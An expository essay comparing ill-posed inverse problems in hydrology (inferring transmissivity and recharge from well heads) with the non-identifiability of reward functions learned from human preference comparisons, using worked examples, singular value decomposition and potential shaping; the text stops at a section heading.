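# Non-uniqueness of inferred reward functions compared with ill-posed inverse problems in hydrology

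## Inferring aquifer properties and rewards from indirect data

An inverse problem is the task of inferring hidden causes or properties from their observed effects. Hydrologists solve one when they use water levels in wells to estimate how easily water flows through an aquifer, a layer of rock or sediment that holds and transmits water. AI developers solve one when they use people's choices between pairs of answers to estimate a reward function, a rule that gives every possible answer a score. In both cases, many different solutions can fit the data equally well but can give different results once conditions change, for example when a new well field starts pumping or a language model begins to write answers unlike any that people compared.

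*Identification of aquifer heterogeneity through inverse methods* (Ackerer, Carrera and Delay, 2023) introduces the subject with a famous example of such inference, the discovery of Neptune. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier started from unexplained irregularities in the motion of Uranus. He looked for the parameter values that best fitted a model of the known bodies, and he also changed the model by adding a planet and solving for its position and mass. Both steps, like every inversion, required a forward model, which is a rule for calculating predicted effects from assumed causes.

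### Groundwater

Hydraulic head is the water level measured in a well. Groundwater flows from high head to low head. According to Darcy's law, the flow through a strip of aquifer one metre wide equals the slope of the head multiplied by the transmissivity, which expresses how easily the aquifer passes water through its full thickness. If the transmissivity is 500 square metres per day and the head falls by one metre per kilometre, half a cubic metre of water passes through each metre of width every day. Recharge is the amount of water that enters from above per unit of area and time, mostly rain that has soaked through the soil.

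When water levels are steady, nothing accumulates underground, so the flow leaving any stretch of aquifer must exceed the flow entering it by the recharge that the stretch receives. For flow in one direction this gives

d/dx (T · dh/dx) + R = 0

where h is head, T transmissivity, R recharge and x the distance along the flow. Pumping counts as negative recharge.

Someone who knew T and R everywhere, and the conditions at the aquifer's edges (such as the level of a river), could solve this equation for the head at every point. Modellers are in the reverse position, because they know the heads at some wells but little about the rest. Zhang (2009) points out in *Modeling Gaussian Random Fields by Anchored Inversion and Monte Carlo Sampling* that field crews can measure transmissivity only at a few places and with high uncertainty. Recharge and boundary conditions are usually unknown too. Carrera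 (2004) adds in *Inverse Problem in Hydrogeology* that heads often respond only weakly to the properties modellers want to estimate.

The usual remedy is calibration. The modeller divides the aquifer into a grid of cells, gives each cell trial values, computes the heads, compares them with those measured in the wells, and adjusts the values until the two agree. The modeller then uses the calibrated model to forecast, for example, how far the water table will fall if a town doubles its pumping, or how a dry decade would affect a spring. A finer grid makes the flow calculation more accurate, but it adds unknowns without adding wells. As Zhang observes, the cells then far outnumber the measurements.

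### Preference learning

The best-known use of preference learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models that drew wide attention with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers score well under the reward model.

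The data are comparisons in which a person reads a prompt x and two answers, y1 and y2, and marks the better one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The annotator prefers an answer that suggests a polite apology with an explanation to one that suggests saying "you were busy". Lambert notes that even when annotators also grade how much better an answer is, developers most often keep only which answer was preferred.

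To get from choices to scores, developers need a forward model of choice. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r is the reward function, which scores each answer. Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 percent chance of being chosen, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 percent. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a person perceives each answer's score plus a random disturbance and picks the answer with the larger total. If the disturbances are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the choice probabilities are exactly those of the Bradley–Terry model.

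The reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer, which turns the network's internal state at the end of an answer into a single number, r. For each recorded pair, training lowers −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) to make people's choices as probable as possible under the model. Lambert reports that developers commonly go through the data only once, because further passes would fit noise in the data.

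In the last step the developers treat the language model as a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer. They adjust this policy, π, to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second, as *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) explains, keeps the policy close to a reference policy π_ref, typically the model before this step. KL measures how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets its weight. Developers can also use a reward model more simply, by generating several answers to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score.

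An older branch, inverse reinforcement learning, infers rewards from behaviour instead of comparisons. It assumes that people act to maximise their reward over time, perhaps with some randomness, and looks for a reward that would explain their actions. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the largest published application they know of, which used 110 million trips from Google Maps to fit a model of travellers' route preferences with 360 million parameters. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

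### Hadamard's three conditions

In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard defined a problem as well-posed if, for all admissible data, a solution exists, is unique, and depends continuously on the data, so that a small change in the data cannot make the solution jump. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed. Ackerer and colleagues remark that the criteria are loose, for example about which data are "admissible", and that in the earth sciences a unique and stable solution may still describe the ground poorly.

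Hydrologists worry least about the existence condition, though it can fail in very simple cases. For example, a modeller may have three wells in a row along the flow, in an aquifer assumed to be uniform and without recharge. Under the flow equation, the head must then fall in a straight line. If the level in the middle well is five centimetres off that line, because of a reading error or a clay lens that the model omits, no value of T reproduces all three heads. Modellers avoid this problem by seeking a close match instead of an exact one.

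With preference data, there may be no reward function that fits. Bradley–Terry rewards can express only transitive preferences, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives this restriction as a reason to use methods based on game theory. Suppose most people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward function would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Training still produces a reward model. If the three majorities are the same size and each pair appears equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts even odds for every pair, although most people preferred one answer in each.

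Uniqueness fails more often. Ackerer and colleagues retell an example that Emsellem and de Marsily published in 1971. Water crosses zone A and then zone B, and A is twice as transmissive as B, so the head falls twice as steeply in B. With fixed heads at the two ends and no recharge, transmissivities of 200 and 100 produce the same heads as 2,000 and 1,000. The flow is ten times greater in the second case, which would matter a good deal to anyone planning a well field.

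In the Bradley–Terry model, only differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a given prompt does not change the predicted annotator choices. This is a mild case of non-uniqueness because the ranking of those answers stays the same. Zeng and colleagues state that, in general, more than one reward function maximizes the likelihood of the data, and that knowing the reward of one reference answer removes the ambiguity.

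The third condition, stability, fails when small errors in the data cause large errors in the estimate. Darcy's law gives transmissivity as flow divided by slope. If two wells a kilometre apart differ in head by 20 centimetres, an error of 10 centimetres in one reading can halve the apparent slope and double the estimated transmissivity. Mapping transmissivity in detail is even harder, because groundwater flow smooths out the effects of small variations in the rock. Ackerer and colleagues conclude that head data contain too little information about fine-scale variability, even when the head is known everywhere.

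A reward model has a comparable weakness when nearly everyone prefers the same answer. Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the score gap gives ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of people who prefer the first answer. If 98 people out of 100 prefer it, the gap is 3.9. If 99 do, the gap is 4.6, and if all 100 do, no finite gap fits, because the formula gives a probability of 1 only when the gap is infinite. Near an even split, a single vote moves the gap by only about 0.04. Comparisons with the most agreement therefore leave little doubt about the sign of the gap but give the least precise estimates of its size.

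### From the best model to equifinality

Capilla, Gomez and colleagues (2000) describe the traditional approach to calibration as the search for an optimum or best estimate that reproduces the data. Ackerer and colleagues date the first attempt to identify aquifer parameters by an inverse method to 1952. Nearly twenty years later, Emsellem and de Marsily demonstrated that the methods then in use gave arbitrary and unstable results. Groundwater specialists responded by asking what would make the problem well-posed. Carrera and Neuman (1986) showed that adding prior information about the parameters helps, but does not guarantee uniqueness and stability in every case. Yeh (2015), in *Uniqueness, scale, and resolution issues in groundwater model parameter identification*, recounts a controversy in which some hydrologists considered the problem "hopelessly ill-posed".

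A more radical response came from the modelling of how rainfall becomes streamflow. In the 1970s Keith Beven and Mike Kirkby built TOPMODEL, a deliberately simple model that uses the shape of the land to predict which parts of a catchment become saturated and shed water quickly. *A history of TOPMODEL* (Beven, Kirkby and colleagues, 2021) describes how Beven became wary of optimization after an automatic calibration of the model on a small catchment in Yorkshire. The optimized parameters fitted the streamflow slightly better than values from field measurements, but they did so by eliminating the saturated areas that the model was built to represent.

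In 1980, at the University of Virginia, Keith Beven used a mainframe computer to run TOPMODEL with many randomly chosen parameter sets, an approach known as Monte Carlo sampling. Like colleagues there and elsewhere, he separated the "behavioural" sets, which reproduced the observations acceptably, from the rest. He then weighted the predictions of the behavioural sets by how well each had fitted the observations. This was the origin of the GLUE method for representing uncertainty, which he and Andrew Binley published in 1992.

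Experiments of this kind repeatedly produced good fits scattered widely across the range of possible parameters. According to Beven (2001), in *How far can we go in distributed hydrological modelling?*, hydrologists drew opposite lessons from them. A group at the University of Arizona set out to build better algorithms for finding the optimum, while Beven's own group at Lancaster gave up the idea of identifying an optimal model and adopted the concept of equifinality. *Equifinality, data assimilation, and uncertainty estimation in mechanistic modelling* (Freer and Beven, 2001) defines equifinality as the existence of many model structures, and many parameter sets within a structure, that reproduce the observed behaviour acceptably. This is broader than a failure of Hadamard's second condition, because the models need not fit equally well and may differ in their equations as well as their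 parameter values.

Beven argued that even a perfect model needs parameter values for a particular place, and nobody can measure the subsurface everywhere. He was answering the objection that equifinality merely reflects bad models, and that a correct description of the processes would make the parameters identifiable, meaning that the data would fix them uniquely. His answer is correct but limited, because it makes the ambiguity depend on the available measurements. Beven accepted that other kinds of data might eliminate some or all of the surviving models.

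*A manifesto for the equifinality thesis* (Beven, 2005) gives the fullest statement of the position. Geomorphologists had already used the word "equifinality" for similar landscapes that arise from different histories. Beven wrote that modellers knew about non-uniqueness but saw it as an obstacle to finding the true representation, whereas he considered it intrinsic to modelling. He understood that colleagues resisted this view because science is supposed to work towards a single correct description, and because people who pay for forecasts may regard a range of answers as a failure.

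### The same difficulty in reward learning

Researchers recognized non-uniqueness early in the study of reward learning. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, with observing that the problem is ill-posed because even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal and called the existence of such a large set "degeneracy". A reward of zero everywhere always belongs to this set because it makes every policy equally good.

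"Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposed heuristics for choosing one reward from the set that explains the observed policy, favouring a reward that separates this policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. This was closer to the approach of the hydrologists at Arizona than to that of the group at Lancaster.

The hydrological and machine-learning literatures developed largely apart. Zeng and colleagues do call the learning of preference models an inverse problem, but their comparison is with the reconstruction of signals. Rawat and Rust come closest to a systematic comparison across fields. They set inverse reinforcement learning beside dynamic discrete choice, a branch of econometrics that also infers preferences from sequences of decisions, and find that the two fields arrived at similar mathematics from independent origins and share the problem of multiple rewards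 that explain the same behaviour. The detailed correspondence between aquifers and rewards is an original construction from the two literatures, and it starts from these pairings:

| Part of the problem | Groundwater | Preference learning |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown parameters | Transmissivity, recharge, boundary conditions | The reward function, held in the weights of a reward model |
| Forward model | The flow equation | The Bradley–Terry model |
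| Observations | Heads in wells, sometimes flows | Recorded choices between answers |
| Forecast | Heads and flows under new pumping or recharge | Behaviour of a policy optimized for the reward |

The analogy is weakest in the last row. A hydrologist forecasts by solving the same flow equation again with new inputs. An AI developer, instead of reusing the Bradley–Terry model, gives the inferred reward to an optimizer that searches for high-scoring answers, so the reward itself influences which new cases arise. The quantities in the first row also differ. Transmissivity is a property of the ground, and a pumping test at a well can measure it roughly. A reward function assigns a number to each answer on the assumption that people's choices follow such numbers, and where preferences are circular, there is no true reward function to recover.

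## Parameters and rewards that the data cannot tell apart

### Two aquifers with the same water levels

Imagine a strip of uniform aquifer between two parallel rivers that lie L metres apart. Both rivers stand at the same level, which serves as zero for all heads, and rain adds recharge R evenly along the strip. The flow equation then gives the head at a distance x from one river as

h(x) = R · x · (L − x) / (2T)

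so the water table forms a low mound that peaks halfway between the rivers. If L is 1,000 metres, R is 0.001 metres per day and T is 100 square metres per day, the head at the midpoint is 1.25 metres. If R is 0.002 and T is 200, the head there is again 1.25 metres. The two aquifers also agree at every other point, because R and T enter the formula only through their ratio. A hundred more wells would measure that ratio a hundred more times.

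The aquifers do differ in how much water passes through them. Half the recharge drains into each river, so each metre of riverbank receives half a cubic metre of water per day with the lower values and one cubic metre with the higher ones.

Hill and Osterby (2003), in *Determining extreme parameter correlation in ground water models*, state that this ambiguity generally exists in groundwater models that have head observations but no significant measured or imposed flows. They warn that even experienced modellers can overlook it in complicated models. More recently, Kumar (2026), in *Request for Assistance with PEST++ Identifiability and Parameter Bound Issues*, asked other users of MODFLOW, a widely used groundwater program, for help with a calibration. Richard Winston replied that heads alone allow at best an estimate of the ratio of recharge to hydraulic conductivity (transmissivity divided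 by aquifer thickness).

### The null space

Logarithms turn the ratio into a difference:

ln h = ln R − ln T + ln(x(L − x)/2)

Every well therefore responds to changes in ln R and ln T with the same coefficients, 1 and −1. Writing the coefficients for each well as a row gives a matrix A whose rows are all (1, −1).

Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorization, sorts the directions in which parameters can change by their effect on the observations. Ramgraber and Bestuzheva (2026), in *Bounding the Null Space*, write it as A = U S Vᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions in parameter space. S holds the singular values, which measure how strongly the predicted observations respond to a step in each direction, and the columns of U describe how the response varies from well to well. The null space consists of the directions whose singular value is zero, plus any that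 have no singular value because the parameters outnumber the observations. A modeller can move the parameters any distance along these directions without changing the fit.

For n wells between the two rivers, the singular values are √(2n) and 0. The first corresponds to raising ln R and lowering ln T by the same amount, which changes the ratio of recharge to transmissivity, and the second to raising both equally, which multiplies recharge and transmissivity by the same factor. Adding wells increases the first singular value and makes the estimate of the ratio more precise, but the second stays at 0.

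Real models have much larger null spaces. *Joint inference of groundwater-recharge and hydraulic-conductivity fields from head data* (Erdal and Cirpka, 2016) gives about 10,000 parameters for a typical two-dimensional model with a separate value in every cell, and up to a million for a three-dimensional one. If 50 wells each supply one steady head, small steps along at least 9,950 of the 10,000 independent directions in parameter space have no effect on the fit.

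Hill and Osterby compared two ways of detecting the problem. The simpler one is to compute the correlation between the estimates of two parameters, which approaches 1 or −1 when the data cannot separate them. They found that coefficients that rounded to 1.00 in absolute value were good indicators of the problem, but that smaller coefficients did not guarantee unique estimates. The other method, singular value decomposition, was harder to interpret, but it worked even when the computed responses of the heads to the parameters were one to two significant digits less accurate than the correlation method required. If both methods fail, the modeller usually has to repeat the calibration from different starting values and see whether the estimates differ.

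### Curved sets of solutions

The river example is unusually simple because logarithms make it exactly linear. Ramgraber and Bestuzheva's smallest test case is a row of ten cells, each 10 metres wide, with water injected at one end and extracted at the other. The heads in the fourth and seventh cells are known exactly, at 10 and 7 metres. Between these cells the water crosses three interfaces, each with its own transmissivity, and loses 3 metres of head on the way. If q is the flow per metre of width, Darcy's law gives

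10q · (1/T1 + 1/T2 + 1/T3) = 3

Suppose q is 50 square metres per day. Three transmissivities of 500 then fit, with a head loss of 1 metre at each interface. Transmissivities of 250, 1,000 and 1,000 also fit, with losses of 2, 0.5 and 0.5 metres. The average of these two solutions, 375, 750 and 750, does not fit, because its losses total 2.67 metres instead of 3.

The solutions lie on a curved surface, which Ramgraber and Bestuzheva call a null manifold. Near any solution, a flat null space approximates this surface well. Moving from (500, 500, 500) to (490, 505, 505) changes the total head loss by less than a millimetre. A step 25 times as long in the same direction, to (250, 625, 625), changes the head loss by 60 centimetres.

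The heads still rule out some values. When Ramgraber and Bestuzheva computed the range of each transmissivity that was compatible with the physics and the measurements, the lower limits rose but the upper limits did not change. A very low transmissivity would by itself cause a greater loss of head than the measurements allow, but a very high one is possible if a lower one nearby makes up the loss. With q at 50, none of the three transmissivities can be below 167.

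### When heads are known everywhere

More wells would help in that row of cells, because measuring the head in every cell would give the head loss at each interface. Yeh cites a 1960 proof by Nelson that if the head is known everywhere under steady flow, one value of conductivity in each stream tube determines all the others in that tube. A stream tube is a channel whose sides follow the flow, so no water crosses them. The known value gives the flow through the tube, and dividing that flow by the slope of the head gives the conductivity elsewhere.

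This reasoning works only if the modeller knows how much water enters the tube along the way. Erdal and Cirpka show that, when recharge is unknown too, even a complete map of heads at every moment is not enough. For steady flow in one direction the reason is easy to see. A modeller can take the measured heads, choose any transmissivity field at all, and calculate

R = −d/dx (T · dh/dx)

The resulting recharge reproduces the heads exactly. When the heads vary over time, the modeller can still match them by also adjusting the aquifer's storage capacity.

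Erdal and Cirpka illustrate this with an aquifer containing a square block 100 times less permeable than its surroundings, where the head drops from 50 metres in the west to 8 metres in the east. When they removed the block, making the aquifer uniform, they reproduced exactly the same heads by adding strong positive and negative recharge along the block's former edges, although the flow velocities were quite different. Because recharge can be negative, it can replace any variation in transmissivity without changing the heads. The reverse is not always possible, since transmissivity cannot be negative.

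Flexible models make such exchanges easier. *Causal Hybrid Modeling with Double Machine Learning* (Cohrs, Varando and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a neighbouring field, ecosystem respiration. A common model multiplies a base rate by Q^((t − t_ref)/10), where t is the air temperature, t_ref is a reference temperature, and Q is the factor by which respiration grows with 10 degrees of warming. Suppose a neural network estimates the base rate and temperature is one of its inputs. For any positive c, the network can multiply its output by c^((t − t_ref)/10) while Q becomes Q/c, and the predictions stay the same. If the true Q is 1.5, the network could absorb the whole temperature effect and leave Q estimated as 1, which would wrongly suggest that respiration does not depend on temperature. Cohrs and colleagues point out that training arrives at one of these solutions by chance, or because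 of the network's architecture and the learning algorithm, without guidance from physical knowledge.

### Constants that cancel in comparisons

The Bradley–Terry model leads to the same matrix as the two rivers. The log-odds of a choice, ln(p / (1 − p)), equal the difference between the two scores. Each comparison therefore adds a row with a 1 and a −1, and moving along the null direction adds the same number to both scores. Doubling recharge and transmissivity likewise adds ln 2 to the logarithm of each.

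This added constant can be any function C(x) of the prompt, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility. An annotator who prefers one of two answers to a medical question would give the same label whether both were sound or both were dangerous. Similarly, a poem with a score of 3 is not necessarily better than a medical answer with a score of 1.

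The number of free constants depends on which answers people have compared. The data form a graph in which each answer is a point and each comparison is a line between two points. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that if the graph is connected and some set of scores reproduces the choice probabilities, those scores are unique up to a single constant. If people compared A only with B, and C only with D, there are two constants, and the data do not determine the gap between A and C. Finite data must meet a stricter condition, which *ResponseRank* (2025) takes from classical results. The graph must be strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from every answer to every other, so the condition fails if any answer has won all its comparisons.

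*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that preference datasets for language models often contain only one pair of answers per prompt. Their comparison graphs therefore consist mostly of separate pairs. The reward model connects these pairs by giving related scores to answers with similar features inside the model. According to *ResponseRank*, meaningful comparisons are possible only between items or features connected by similar training comparisons.

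### Reward scale and choice noise

The ratio of recharge to transmissivity has a close counterpart in the ratio of reward differences to noise. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a model in which the value that a person perceives in an answer varies around a mean r with a standard deviation s. The probability of preferring the first answer is

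P = Φ((r1 − r2) / √(s1² + s2²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying every r and every s by the same positive number leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

The Bradley–Terry model removes this ambiguity by fixing the size of the noise in advance. A hydrologist could do the same by assuming a recharge of 0.001 metres per day and reporting a transmissivity of 100, but this unique answer would be only as reliable as the assumed recharge. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that doubling the noise is equivalent to halving every reward difference, so an annotator who chose the better option 90 percent of the time would choose it only 75 percent of the time.

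If the noise were the same for every pair, an error in its size would only multiply all the rewards by the same factor. But people disagree more about some questions than others. A 60–40 split corresponds to a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.4, whether everyone is nearly indifferent or two groups hold strong and opposite views. Fang and colleagues note that the model can represent disagreement only as a smaller gap. They also prove that additional labels recording whether each answer exceeds two quality thresholds would determine both the mean and the spread.

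*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* lets the noise scale vary with the prompt. One pair per prompt is too little data to fit this scale together with the policy, so the method estimates the scale separately, restricts it to between 0.5 and 2, and sets its geometric mean to 1. Even within those limits, log-odds of 1 are compatible with any reward gap from 0.5 to 2.

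Xing allows the noise to vary from pair to pair, and writes the log-odds of a choice as

ℓ = η + β · Δ

Δ is the difference in reward that a person would recognize after considering all the relevant information. β measures how much attention the person gives to that difference, and η is a default tendency, such as favouring a familiar format or the answer shown first. If 73 percent of people choose the first answer, the log-odds are 1. This could result from Δ = 1 and β = 1, or from Δ = 10 and β = 0.1, as when one answer contains a serious error that few readers notice. Xing calls comparisons "hard because close" when the answers have similar value, and "hard because hidden" when the difference is large but takes effort to detect.

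For any reward function and any levels of attention, some set of default tendencies reproduces the observed choice probabilities exactly. Xing proves this by solving the equation above for η. The proof closely resembles Erdal and Cirpka's argument that any transmissivity field fits if the modeller can choose the recharge. If the analyst assumes that there are no default tendencies, the reward can no longer rank any compared pair against the majority. The data still do not determine the size of the difference in reward within any pair, and neither a larger reward model nor more comparisons of the same kind will change that.

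### Potential shaping

Some rewards apply to a sequence of steps instead of a single answer. In the standard formulation, an agent moves from state to state, each step earns a reward, and the return of the whole sequence, or trajectory, is the sum of these rewards. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, reduces the weight of each later step. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, analyse what different kinds of data reveal about such rewards. An important source of ambiguity is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. It assigns a number Φ(s) to every state s, with zero for states that end the task, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a:

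R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a robot moves from its dock to a shelf and then to an exit, where the task ends. It earns 0 for the first move and 10 for the second, and γ is 0.9, so the return is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Now let Φ be 10 at the shelf and 0 elsewhere. Under the shaped reward, the first move earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 and the second earns 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. The return is still 9, but the robot now earns it for reaching the shelf instead of the exit.

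In a longer trajectory, the potential of every intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. All trajectories from the same start therefore shift by the same amount, and comparisons between them do not change. Similarly, in the row of cells, the two wells determined the total loss of head between them but not how it was divided among the interfaces.

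For a language model, the prompt is the starting state, and annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt, so Φ can take a different value at each prompt without affecting any comparison. The constant C(x) is therefore a special case of potential shaping.

### What each type of comparison determines

Skalse and colleagues assume unlimited data and people who choose exactly as the model predicts. Their noisy comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to returns, with a known noise level. In noiseless comparisons, people always choose the option with the higher return. A fragment is any finite piece of a trajectory, and a lottery is a gamble whose outcome is a trajectory.

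| Data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Changing rewards for impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state; changing rewards for steps that the agent can never reach |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least multiplying by a positive number and changing rewards for impossible steps; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero |
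| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least the changes listed for noisy whole trajectories, and multiplying by a positive number |
| Noiseless comparisons of lotteries over whole trajectories | Exactly the changes listed for noisy whole trajectories, and multiplying by a positive number |

Noisy comparisons of fragments narrow down the reward the most because they are flexible enough to include comparisons of a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero. In the robot example, people would be equally likely to choose the first move or doing nothing under the original reward, but would almost always choose the move under the shaped reward. Developers do not usually ask annotators to compare an answer with nothing, so comparisons of complete answers are closer to comparisons of whole trajectories.

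Choices between lotteries determine how large one difference in reward is relative to another, even when the choices contain no noise. For example, someone who prefers B for certain to an even gamble between A and C must value B above the average of A and C. These choices do not determine the overall unit of reward.

### Information from inconsistent choices

Noisy comparisons can determine more about a reward function than perfect ones, because how often people choose the lower-reward answer depends on the size of the gap between the rewards. If three answers have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 under one reward function and 0, 1 and 10 under another, a perfectly consistent annotator would rank them in the same order in both cases. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would choose the third answer over the second 73 percent of the time in the first case and 99.99 percent of the time in the second.

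Someone who estimates rewards from choices between pairs needs some of the choices to be inconsistent, because consistent choices would reveal only the order of the rewards. Errors in well readings have no such use. They come from the measuring tape or from a mistake in the surveyed height of the well, and their size does not depend on the aquifer's transmissivity. A hydrologist averages repeated readings to reduce the error, which gives a head in metres.

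This advantage depends on knowing the form of the noise, and Skalse and colleagues stress that it would not hold for many other kinds of noise. If annotators pressed the wrong button on 10 percent of pairs, whatever the answers were, every comparison would split 90–10, and the data would not show how much better one answer was than the other. Smaller differences in the form of the noise matter too. Suppose 75 percent of people prefer the better answer in one pair and 99 percent do in another. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the second gap in reward is 4.2 times as large as the first, but with normally distributed noise of constant size, it is 3.4 times as large.

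The calculation also requires the true choice frequencies, and estimating them takes many votes on the same pair or on very similar pairs. The amount of noise also matters, because votes are nearly unanimous with too little noise and close to coin flips with too much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) derives a limit on what an optimizer can achieve with noisy preferences, and the limit depends on the noise scale divided by the variation in the true rewards.

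### Accuracy and length

Knowing the noise exactly does not help when two features of the answers always change together. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum, w1 × accuracy + w2 × length, and developers have collected any number of labels on two pairs of answers. In the first pair, the better answer has one more unit of accuracy and one more unit of length than the worse answer. In the second pair, the better answer has two more units of each.

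With weights (1, 0), which reward only accuracy, the gaps are 1 and 2, so the model predicts that 73 and 88 percent of people will choose the better answer. The gaps and predictions are the same with weights (0, 1), which reward only length, and with any others that add up to 1. These include (0.5, 0.5), which reward both equally, (3, −2), which penalize length, and (−1, 2), which penalize accuracy.

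The differences between the answers form a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (2, 2). Its singular values are √10 and 0, and the null direction is (1, −1), along which one weight rises as the other falls. Ramgraber and Bestuzheva use the same condition, w1 + w2 = 1, as their minimal example of a null space. The solutions form a straight line, so the average of two solutions is also a solution, which is not true for the row of cells. Because the noise is known, the sum of the weights can be determined to be 1, whereas noiseless choices would determine only that it is positive. Knowing the noise does not determine how the sum is divided between the weights, but a pair in which the more accurate answer was also the shorter one could.

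Mathematical guarantees for reward learning do not always resolve this kind of ambiguity. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) consider rewards that are weighted sums of features and estimate the weights from n expert demonstrations. They prove that the squared error in the weights falls at a fast rate, in proportion to 1/n. However, they measure the error with the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. The loss is flat along a null direction, so errors in that direction add nothing to the measured error. In the accuracy and length example, the same kind of measure would put the distance between (1, 0) and (0, 1) at zero.

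### Exact, weak and tolerated ambiguity

In the examples so far, the solutions make identical predictions for every observation of the kind available. This is exact non-identifiability, and collecting more of the same data cannot remove it. Weak identification is less severe, because enough data would determine the answer, but the data at hand are too few or too noisy. In the aquifer between two rivers, a head measurement at any well identifies the ratio R/T, but the head 10 metres from a river is only 5 centimetres. A reading error of 2 centimetres makes the ratio uncertain by 40 percent there, compared with 1.6 percent at the midpoint.

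A small change turns the example of accuracy and length into a case of weak identification. Suppose the answers in the second pair differ by 2 units of accuracy and 1.9 of length. Weights of (1, 0) predict that 88.1 percent of people will choose the better answer, and weights of (0, 1) predict 87.0 percent. Even if the other pair has already fixed the sum of the weights, it takes roughly 3,600 labels for this difference to reach two standard errors. If the length difference is 1.99, it takes about a hundred times as many. Xing finds a similar relationship for limited attention: the number of labels needed to tell which of two answers is better is proportional to 1/(β²δ²), where β is the attention and δ is the size of the gap. Halving the attention therefore quadruples the number of labels.

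In a singular value decomposition, weak identification appears as a small singular value and exact non-identifiability as a singular value of zero. Rounding error can make the two hard to distinguish in practice. The difference may also matter little to a developer if a weakly identified question needs 380,000 more labels on one pair, though a larger budget would help with that question and not with one that has no answer.

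Equifinality is wider than either, and its extent depends on how close a fit the modeller requires. If heads within 5 centimetres of the measured 1.25 metres are good enough, R/T can be up to 4 percent higher or lower, and the line of exact solutions becomes a narrow band. Some tolerance is also necessary in practice. Ramgraber and Bestuzheva could not use a standard random sampler to explore the solutions that fitted their two heads exactly, because a random proposal has zero probability of landing on the null manifold. They had to allow errors of 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 metres.

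The measure of fit matters as much as the tolerance. If developers judge reward models only by the share of pairs they rank correctly, weights of (1, 0) and (10, 0) are equally good. But where 73 percent of people choose the better answer, weights of (10, 0) predict that more than 99.99 percent will. Developers who tested the predicted probabilities would therefore reject (10, 0) but not (0, 1). Similarly, a hydrologist who tightens the tolerance from 5 centimetres to 1 reduces the uncertainty in R/T from 4 percent to 0.8 percent, but a recharge of 0.001 with a transmissivity of 100 still fits as well as 0.002 with 200.

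## When equally good fits lead to different forecasts or policies

### Forecasts for the aquifer between two rivers

In the aquifer between two rivers, a recharge of 0.001 metres per day with a transmissivity of 100 square metres per day fits the heads exactly as well as 0.002 with 200. Whether the choice between these pairs matters depends on the forecast. If a drought halves the recharge, the ratio of recharge to transmissivity halves too, so the head at the midpoint falls from 1.25 to 0.625 metres with either pair.

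A town may instead want to install a line of wells along the midpoint, parallel to the rivers, and take q = 0.2 cubic metres of water per day from each metre of the line. Half of the effect spreads to each side, across L/2 metres of aquifer, so by Darcy's law the wells lower the head at the midpoint by

(q/2) · (L/2) / T = qL / (4T)

The drop is 0.5 metres if the transmissivity T is 100 and 0.25 metres if T is 200. Heads measured before pumping determine only the ratio, but the drop depends on T alone, so these measurements cannot show which forecast is right.

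With both pairs of values, the wells take water that would otherwise have drained into the rivers, reducing the flow to each metre of riverbank by 0.1 cubic metres per day. This reduction is 20 percent of the earlier flow with the lower values but 10 percent with the higher ones.

The drought forecast also depends on how the drought is assumed to reduce recharge. If the drought lowers recharge by 0.0005 metres per day instead of by half, the head falls to 0.625 metres with the first pair but only to 0.94 metres with the second.

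### Forecast error variance

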